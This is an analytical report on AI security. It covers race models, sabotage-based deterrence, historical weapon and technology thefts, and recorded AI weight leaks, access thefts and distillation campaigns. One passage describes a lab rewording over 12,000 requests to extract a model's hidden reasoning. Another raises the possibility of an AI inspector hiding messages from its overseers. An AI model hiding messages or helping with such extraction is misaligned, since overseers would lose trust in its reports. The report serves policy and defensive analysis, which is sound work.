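Bostrom noted that once all developers have the same algorithms, the remaining differences between them come mostly from computing power and data. By that reasoning, sharing data as well would narrow the gap between rivals further, though Bostrom did not assess data sharing separately.

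He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It gives governments and the public more time to prepare, but it can intensify a race, and it lets a government see exactly when to take over a leading project. He was much more positive about sharing safety methods, which he called "unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. Developers find it easier to fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, which they can test, so outside critics are especially useful on safety. He also welcomed openness about goals because rivals who can accept each other's aims have less reason to rush, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model.

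Bostrom's conclusion about power is more debatable. He accepted that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the future, but it also makes a "singleton" less likely. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. Such a body could stop anyone from using a technology that strongly favours attackers. Bostrom tentatively judged that the political effects of openness increase existential risk on balance. Readers who think permanent tyranny is the greater danger could accept all his reasoning and conclude the opposite. His concern about close competition is not separate evidence for the race model, since he helped to write that model and relied on it here.

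### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that some insecurity is useful. If one state were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would fear that the state would either dominate them or lose control of the AI. They would therefore try to stop the project. They might first spy on it, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at its data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to race for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and says it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

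Better security can undermine deterrence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100, the present balance at 50 and a sabotaged project at 20. Trying for sole control is worthwhile only if the chance of sabotage is below 62.5%. At an 80% chance, the attempt has an expected value of 36, so the government doesn't make it. If better security cuts the chance to 40%, the expected value rises to 68 and deterrence fails. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 for much the same reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings that nobody will fortify giant data centres.

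They nevertheless want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists and from insiders who might publish them on principle. They argue that security strong enough to also stop a superpower would take years and drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. In terms of RAND's table of attackers, they want to stop criminals and insiders but accept that the top states will get in. This is consistent because those attackers have very different budgets. But a state that steals a dangerous model becomes another place from which terrorists can steal it, and the original developer can't control how well the state guards its copy.

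The theory also treats theft as a kind of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues list stolen weights alongside covert attacks on training, but theft leaves the developer's model intact. In Armstrong's model, a theft that everyone knows about narrows the lead and makes the leader more reckless, whereas sabotage could slow or stop the leader. Rivals who find theft easier than sabotage may keep the race close instead of ending it.

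Another weakness of secret sabotage as a deterrent is that the victim may not recognise it as an attack. Training is unpredictable, which, as the paper points out, gives saboteurs cover. But a developer that mistakes an attack for a software fault will repair the fault and carry on. To deter the developer, the attacker has to reveal something about what it did, which invites retaliation and helps the developer fix the vulnerability. Nuclear deterrence does not have this problem, since nobody would mistake a nuclear strike for an accident.

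*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing or wrecking a whole model could erase much of a developer's lead, which makes it unwise to race for a large lead. It concedes that AI might strengthen computer defences enough to reliably prevent such attacks. If it did, the leader would have a better chance of keeping its advantage, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would come to depend on missiles.

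### Secrecy that concentrates power and hides recklessness

The race models count a race as a success if the winner's AI does what the winner wants, which would do little to reassure anyone who distrusts the winner. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and decide its values. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for helping to found OpenAI.

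On one view, tight security can itself help cause a permanent catastrophe. A company with perfect security could stay ahead for years because nobody could copy its work. It might keep its best system for its own use and let each employee see only a small part of the project, so that hardly anyone knew enough to object. Its leaders could cut safety tests or train the system to be loyal to themselves, and the rules that kept out spies would also keep out regulators and journalists. Outsiders might be able to respond only if something leaked.

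Parts of this account already describe the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before government officials knew it existed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

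Whether a leak would help depends on how dangerous the monopoly is. At an enmity of 0.5 in Armstrong's model, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes every precaution. If a leak cuts its lead to 0.4, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%. Even a leak that removed all danger of tyranny would then reduce the total risk only if the leader's chance of imposing tyranny had been above 20%. Some people would put the chance that high for a secretive company or government with superintelligence, and nothing in the model rules out their estimate.

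Theft is still a poor way to end a monopoly on an AI system. The most capable thief is usually another powerful state, and two secretive governments with the same system are not obviously better for everyone else than one. Publishing the weights would spread power more widely, but it would also arm terrorists and could not be reversed.

A better approach is for developers to protect their files but disclose what they are doing. A regulator can learn that a dangerous model exists, what it can do and whether it has failed its tests without seeing its weights. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and that they protect employees who speak out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers could share sensitive commercial details with a government at little risk if the government keeps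 them secure.

That proviso matters a great deal because a regulator's file on each company's progress would contain exactly the information that the spying laggard in the table needs. Reporting to a government also does nothing to restrain the government itself, which may be the actor most able to use advanced AI to hold power permanently. Disclosing safety failures more widely, while withholding only the technical details, would provide some check on both.

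### Verification that does not reveal designs

Rivals also need a way to reassure each other. In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the laggard 0.9, both capabilities are public, and enmity is 0.5. If both promised to take every precaution, the leader would still win and there would be no risk of disaster. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the laggard could then cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.7 and winning, for a payoff of almost 0.7. The leader therefore can't rely on the laggard's promise unless it can check that the laggard is keeping it.

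Theft makes cheating more tempting. If the laggard first steals enough to reach 1.1, it can win with its safety just under 0.9, and its gain from breaking the promise doubles from about 0.2 to about 0.4. Security and verification therefore support each other, since preventing theft also reduces the incentive to cheat.

An ordinary inspection might reveal the designs that the developer is trying to protect, because a human inspector would remember what they saw. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector instead, though they call the idea speculative. The system would examine code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the developer was keeping to the agreed rules or creating a dangerous new model. The zero-knowledge proofs mentioned by Zabel and Muehlhauser might confirm particular facts without revealing the secrets behind them, and an AI inspector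 would do roughly the same for a whole project.

Limiting an inspector to short answers protects a model's weights very well, because a thousand yes-or-no verdicts contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, whereas a frontier model's weights run to terabytes. It protects ideas less well, since 125 bytes can hold a sentence, which can be enough to reveal an algorithmic insight. Both sides would have to agree on the questions in advance and make sure that a dishonest inspector could not hide a message in its answers.

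The inspector would also be an insider with access to everything, so both sides would want to know who had trained it and whether anyone had tampered with it. It could examine only the sites it knew about. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That seems plausible for the huge sites used to train frontier models, but much less plausible for the 16 chips that might be enough to run a stolen model.

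Verification could also support a trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research in return. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that it isn't used for weapons. Such a pact works only if the leader can keep its discoveries secret until it chooses to share them, because a laggard that can steal them has no reason to give up anything in return.

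## Historical cases of stolen weapons and industrial technology

In the race models, the modeller chooses how far a theft moves the laggard forward. Real thefts have varied widely in value. A stolen bomb design probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, while criminals and governments could use a stolen hacking tool within weeks of its publication.

### The Soviet bomb and Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on Britain's atomic bomb project, went to New York in 1943 to study uranium enrichment for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The next year he moved to its laboratory at Los Alamos. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he later confessed that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942. He gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, which their scientists copied closely for the bomb they tested in August 1949.

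In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work by one to two years (reported in *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*). The Nuclear Museum and Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs* give much the same figure, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because later writers may simply have repeated Dean. He spoke in the year Fuchs confessed, about four decades before Soviet scientists published their records.

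The people who received the material are better witnesses, though they had reputations to protect. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) quotes an interview with Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, who thought the spies had saved one or two years at most. He pointed out that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the reactors, plutonium and explosives themselves. When some former intelligence officers claimed the bomb as their own success in the 1990s, the scientists were incensed and published the secret record. According to History Today, they admitted that the stolen papers had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said they still had many questions to solve.

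The New Statesman (2019) made the stronger claim that the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 largely because of Fuchs. This is compatible with Flerov's estimate, because if Fuchs saved a year or two, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without him. The evidence does not support the idea that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb without him.

In 1946, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. The forecasters did not know about Fuchs, so their estimate was in effect a rough guess at how long the project would take without him. The first Soviet test came four months before the start of that range and more than four years before its end. But the forecasters could also have been wrong about Soviet engineers or uranium supplies, so the whole difference can't be attributed to spying.

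The time saved was limited because a bomb needs both a design and plutonium. Suppose a hypothetical country needs five years to design a bomb and four to produce the plutonium, and works on both at once. If a stolen blueprint cuts the design work to one year, the country gets the bomb only one year sooner, because it still needs four years to produce the plutonium.

Fuchs had attended a Los Alamos conference on the hydrogen bomb, so when his theft was discovered, American officials had to assume that the Soviet Union knew what was said there. Four days after Fuchs's written confession in January 1950, President Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says it is unclear whether the confession affected that order, but that the case definitely influenced Truman's second directive. In Armstrong's race model, a theft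 that everyone knows about makes the leader take more risks. In this case, the discovery helped push the United States towards a much more powerful weapon.

History Today considers the year or two gained by the thefts insignificant in a confrontation that lasted decades. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists noted that some of the spies may have wanted to create a balance of terror quickly, in case the West started a preventive war. The West was not inclined to exploit its lead, and on this view that restraint is the only reason the thefts changed little.

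The length of a delay matters less than what happens during it. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. Without Fuchs's spying, Stalin would probably have had to decide whether to approve the invasion before he had a tested bomb, though nobody knows whether he would have decided differently.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge trade

The most important stolen centrifuge designs came from a subcontractor. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant with thousands of them can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for the Dutch partner in URENCO, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. It had Khan translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan in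 December 1975 with designs for more than one type of centrifuge and details of the companies that supplied their parts.

The supplier list may have been as useful to Pakistan as the centrifuge drawings. Pakistan could not make many of the components, but European companies were willing to sell them. These sales were often legal because export rules covered complete centrifuges better than their parts.

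There is no agreed estimate of how much time Khan saved Pakistan. By his own account, Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, less than three years after his return, whereas the Dutch had worked on centrifuges since the 1950s. That comparison exaggerates the value of the theft, because any country that started later would have known that centrifuges worked and could have learned something from published research. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

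Khan then sold the technology to other countries. Iran bought drawings and parts from his network in 1987. Libya began buying in the 1990s and also received a bomb design. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. Much of what outsiders know comes from Iranian and Libyan disclosures to international inspectors and from a confession that Khan made on television in 2004 and later retracted. The equipment found in Libya is stronger evidence than Khan's statements.

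Some of his customers benefited more than others. Iran took until 2006 to enrich uranium in a cascade of linked centrifuges. North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant in 2010. Libya spent tens of millions of dollars but gave up its programme in December 2003 without getting a plant to work. A country with few skilled engineers could have the drawings and much of the equipment and still be unable to enrich uranium.

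Governments had several chances to stop Khan. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in the 1970s not to arrest him, because it wanted to watch him instead. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. American and European officials exposed the network in 2003 by stopping a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Iran had received the drawings 16 years earlier. Investigators later found digital copies of centrifuge and bomb designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, and nobody can be sure they found every copy.

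### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into a computer. The US National Security Agency developed it to attack the file-sharing system in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. How the group got it has never been publicly established. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

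On 12 May, four weeks after the leak, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it led hospitals and doctors' surgeries to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. Within hours, a British researcher found a way to switch the program off, which may have prevented worse damage. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

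NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers, whom the same governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently, and it soon spread beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and a White House assessment put the total at more than $10 billion. Not all of that damage was due to the leak, since NotPetya also used passwords collected from infected computers to enter machines that had the patch. The attackers might also have found another exploit if EternalBlue had remained secret.

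No one has estimated how much time the leak saved either government, but the money it saved was probably small compared with the harm. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits, offered up to $1 million for a comparable way into Windows. At that price, the damage NotPetya did was 10,000 times what its main stolen component would have cost to buy. The owner of a dangerous tool therefore can't use its replacement cost to judge how much protection it needs.

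A spy agency can also give away a hacking tool by using it, because the target can copy it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Symantec thought the group had probably copied the tools when the NSA used them to attack the group's computers.

### East German industrial espionage

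East Germany spied on many industries at once, so economists can estimate the effect by comparing industries in which its informants delivered a great deal with those in which they delivered little. No such comparison is possible for Fuchs's contribution to the Soviet bomb project. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson studied East German spying from 1970 to 1989 in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020). They estimated that without it, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German industry was 40% as productive as West German industry, for example, it would otherwise have been about 35% as productive.

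The data came from the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. Its staff logged each piece of scientific and technical information from the West, with the date, the informant's code name and keywords for the contents. The database survived only by luck in the upheaval after the Berlin Wall fell. In a working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) count 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Half the informants sent four items or fewer, while the most productive, code-named "Froebel", sent 5,344 from the East German embassy in Washington.

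East German companies could request stolen technology. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 at least two informants delivered some of what he had requested.

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match about 150,000 items to 16 industrial sectors. They then estimated each sector's total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Their basic equation was:

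Change in the log productivity gap over three years = ρ × (items received in the previous three years ÷ East German output) + other factors

The other factors included patent applications, the size of the gap at the start, and fixed differences between sectors and between years. A negative ρ means that more stolen information was associated with a shrinking gap. In the working paper, ρ was −0.049 with output measured in millions of euros. A typical variation in the flow was 1.4 items per million euros, so the gap shrank by an extra 0.069 log points, or roughly 7%, in a sector with that much more information.

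The Stasi might have placed its spies in sectors that were going to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson ran two tests that used only variation the Stasi had not chosen at the time. One relied on informants who were already active in 1970, and the other on what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the basic method. Glitz and Meyersson also found that East German spying generally did not predict the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the stolen information.

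The benefit was greatest where East Germany was already close behind. The estimated effect was about 12 times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps as in the quarter with the largest, where it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers who were only slightly behind could understand what they received and use it. Libya's experience with centrifuges fits that explanation.

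Most of the gain seemed to come from a few excellent items. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of graded items "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. The pattern is not entirely convincing, because items with low grades also appeared to help more than those with average grades.

Spying also seems to have discouraged East Germany's own research, since sectors that received more information later applied for fewer patents. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, East Germany still fell further behind West Germany, whose productivity in the sector was 376% higher in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. The working paper estimates that without spying the 1989 gap would have been 562%.

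The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The working paper's figures imply that the East–West ratio would have been about 6 percent lower without spying, less than half the published estimate. The study covers only 16 sectors, so ordinary statistical tests can make its results look more certain than they are. Glitz and Meyersson use a stricter test in their online appendix and find that many of the results for output per worker could be due to chance. The study is still good evidence that stolen information can raise civilian productivity. It does not measure what spies contributed to weapons, because it leaves out the military and aerospace sectors, although "military technology" was the second most common keyword in the database.

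### A bomb designed without secrets

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists to design one without secret information. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could do the same. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, because nobody knew which country would be next to get the bomb. The physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year.

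The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, describes how the laboratory kept the experiment fair. The physicists could read only open literature, and they had to communicate with their supervisors in writing so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression. Whatever the physicists wrote became secret immediately.

Selden and Dobson finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They presented the design at Livermore before they learned whether it would have worked. James Frank, a weapons designer who oversaw the project, then told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or truck.

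This weakens the case for guarding designs. If physicists could produce in three person-years the kind of design that Fuchs stole, the design was not the main obstacle to building a bomb. The report estimated that the plant to make the plutonium would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The National Security Archive concludes that access to such material remains the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also says that design information deserves special protection.

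The young physicists had advantages that the scientists at wartime Los Alamos lacked. They knew that a bomb could work, because the United States had used two. They could read 20 years of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, and they had the help of Livermore's computers. Frank ranked them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same work.

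Some of the laboratory's own experts were less impressed by the design. The Nuclear Museum reports that two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, compared it with calculations from computer programs that the young physicists could not use, and found discrepancies. The censors removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the discrepancies were. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on the blog of the historian Alex Wellerstein, adds that the physicists did not build anything, so they never had to cast explosives, shape metal or assemble a device safely.

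Frank recalled that many people after the war believed the bomb depended on a secret that would fit "on a few pieces of paper". He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. Sociologists call this kind of understanding tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and from colleagues and cannot fully write down. It helps explain why the Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb after it had the American design, and why Libya got so little for its money.

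### The thefts that nobody knows about

Lists of famous thefts omit most failed attempts, which makes spying look more successful and more useful than it is. They also omit the many thefts that nobody discovered, which makes spying look rarer than it is. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Fuchs nearly went undetected. He spied for about seven years before American codebreakers identified him from old Soviet messages. If they had failed to break the codes, historians might have credited the 1949 bomb to Soviet scientists alone. Khan became notorious partly because his customers' programmes frightened other governments, and a thief who sold to one discreet buyer would have been much harder to notice.

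Ladish and Heim argue that most attempts to protect systems as important and complex as AGI have failed, and give the Manhattan Project as an example. They also point to a longer list of serious breaches compiled by Muehlhauser. They collected failures to learn from them, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how often security fails. Such an estimate would also have to include the secrets that nobody stole. The Allies hid their success in breaking German ciphers throughout the Second World War and for decades afterwards, even though thousands of people worked on it.

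The Stasi database is much better in this respect. It includes worthless items as well as valuable ones, and West Germany exposed few of the informants at the time. But it records only deliveries, so it omits failed attempts to get information, and it covers one unusually large and well-organised spy service.

The historical record cannot contain a theft that ended in human extinction, because no one would be left to record it. Stolen designs have helped several countries work towards nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk from each theft, but it would be a mistake to treat that risk as zero.

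### Software that a thief can copy whole

Fuchs and Khan stole instructions that someone still had to build from, whereas the Shadow Brokers published a finished product. This explains much of the difference in speed.

| What was taken | What the taker still needed | Time from theft or leak to result |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb design | Reactors, plutonium, explosives and skilled staff | About four years to a test |
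| Centrifuge designs and supplier details | Parts, uranium and skilled engineers | Under three years to first enrichment, by Khan's account |
| EternalBlue | A harmful program to spread with it | Four weeks to WannaCry |

Stolen model weights would be more like EternalBlue than a bomb design, although the thief would still need chips to run them. A lack of tacit knowledge would be a smaller obstacle because the developer's staff have already applied their skill in training the model. The thief needs engineers who can run a model, who are much easier to find than engineers who can build a leading one.

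Stolen algorithmic insights are more like the documents that reached the Stasi, because a rival still has to use them to build its own model. If the East German pattern holds, these insights will help most when the rival is already close behind. Stolen weights may instead help most when the rival is far behind and could not soon have built the model itself.

A finished model is also harder to neutralise after a theft than an exploit is. Before EternalBlue leaked, Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability it used, and the exploit became less useful with every computer that installed the patch. A developer can't update a stolen copy of its model. Defenders could repair particular flaws that the model finds in their software, but it could still look for others or help with other kinds of attack.

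A business like Khan's would also be easier to run if the product were software. His network needed workshops, middlemen and ships, and governments exposed it by stopping one of those ships. Someone who resold a stolen model could send the same file to every customer at almost no cost. Customers might still have to buy chips, which governments can try to track, but there would be no shipment of the model itself to intercept.

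## Recorded thefts, leaks and copying at AI companies

Very few thefts of models from AI companies are publicly known. Outsiders have more often taken documents, used models without permission, or trained their own models on answers from the companies' models.

### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model Llama to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. RAND counted one other leak, in January 2024, when an employee of a Mistral customer posted online a model that Mistral had supplied for early use. Neither leak seems to have needed a break-in, because the developers had already given copies to outsiders. Meta published Llama's successor for anyone to download in July 2023, so the Llama leak gave the public a model of that kind only four or five months early.

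In October 2026 criminals gained access to model weights through a supplier, Fireworks AI, an American start-up that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports the company's admission that, for some accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". "Incomplete" could mean half-trained models or partial copies. The thieves did not have to break into the customers that owned the models, though these models were probably well behind the frontier.

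At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their model weights, and how they defend against such attempts. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that the public knows of few such thefts. The companies did not immediately comment.

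### Stolen know-how

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files about the machines that train AI models to his personal cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages.

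A Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer while he was still uploading files, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of his company's documents on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it seem that he was at the office.

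In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer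 Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case shows that one employee could take hundreds of confidential files from Google over the course of a year. It is much weaker evidence of how useful the files were to anyone else. The jury did not have to decide whether a Chinese company had built anything with them. A chip design is also no use without a factory that can make the chip, much as the Soviet Union needed plutonium as well as a bomb design.

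In July 2024 the New York Times first reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

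### Stolen access

In spring 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without permission. They had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which works like a password and lets software send requests to a model. The access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the incident, based on the risk report that Anthropic published in August.

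Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

The same risk report describes a bigger gap on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The biological filters did not run there from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse.

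For some purposes, access to a model is as useful as a stolen copy. Someone who wants help with one weapon doesn't need the weights, and two weeks with an unfiltered model might be enough. They also don't have to pay for chips to run it. But the developer can cut off access, and may have a record of everything the intruder asked.

Most criminals who steal access seem to want to resell it. Greig reports that Google's investigators had seen thieves run up more than $100,000 of charges in a day on a victim's account, and as much as $1 million before the victim shut them out. But stolen access can also lead to tampering. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to some of its stored data. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), an attacker used that key to find other passwords, then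 placed an altered version of Anthropic's coding extension in Cursor's online marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users received a version that tried to open a hidden way into their computers.

### How distillation works

Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can do much the same to a model it doesn't own:

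1. It collects prompts, such as programming problems or conversations with its own users.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It throws away bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved answers one token at a time.
5. It may then set the student new tasks and use the teacher to grade the results.

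The fourth step adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

Loss = −ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token), averaged over all the tokens

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, the loss for that token is 2.3. Raising the probability to 50% cuts the loss to 0.69. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even on problems outside the examples.

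A company distilling its own model can train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the token the teacher produced, so it needs more answers to learn as much. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself. Anthropic's models therefore summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lab that tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests to obtain the full reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

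Distillation works best for skills that show in text, such as programming, using software tools and solving problems step by step. It does not give the rival the teacher's weights, design or the methods that produced it, and it may not transfer skills that none of the prompts required. Anthropic says the teacher's safeguards do not transfer either. Its research also found that distillation can improve a student's biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a developer can't make distillation safe just by having its model refuse dangerous questions.

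The rival also needs a capable student model to start with, and chips to train it. If the rival had 151 million answers with 2,000 useful tokens each, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, which would cost about $7.5 million at an assumed price of $25 per million. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, training a trillion-weight student on those tokens once would occupy 1,000 chips for 52 days. This would add about 3% to the computation already needed to train the student from scratch on 10 trillion tokens.

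### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic says it observed more than 151 million exchanges in a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba between May and July 2026. It calls this the largest distillation attack it has measured. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about one exchange per account every 100 seconds. Anthropic also published figures for four other Chinese developers, but the periods differ too much to compare the totals directly.

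| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

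Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to its model, Claude, and that both saved exchanges for training. Moonshot presented Claude's answers as its own model's. The forwarding also leaked sensitive data to Anthropic, an American company, including surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military and working passwords for a Russian government database.

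In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. The White House had gone further in April, accusing actors that Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes as "China-backed".

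China rejects these accusations. Its embassy in Washington responded to earlier ones by saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported. The government has also threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the claims as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

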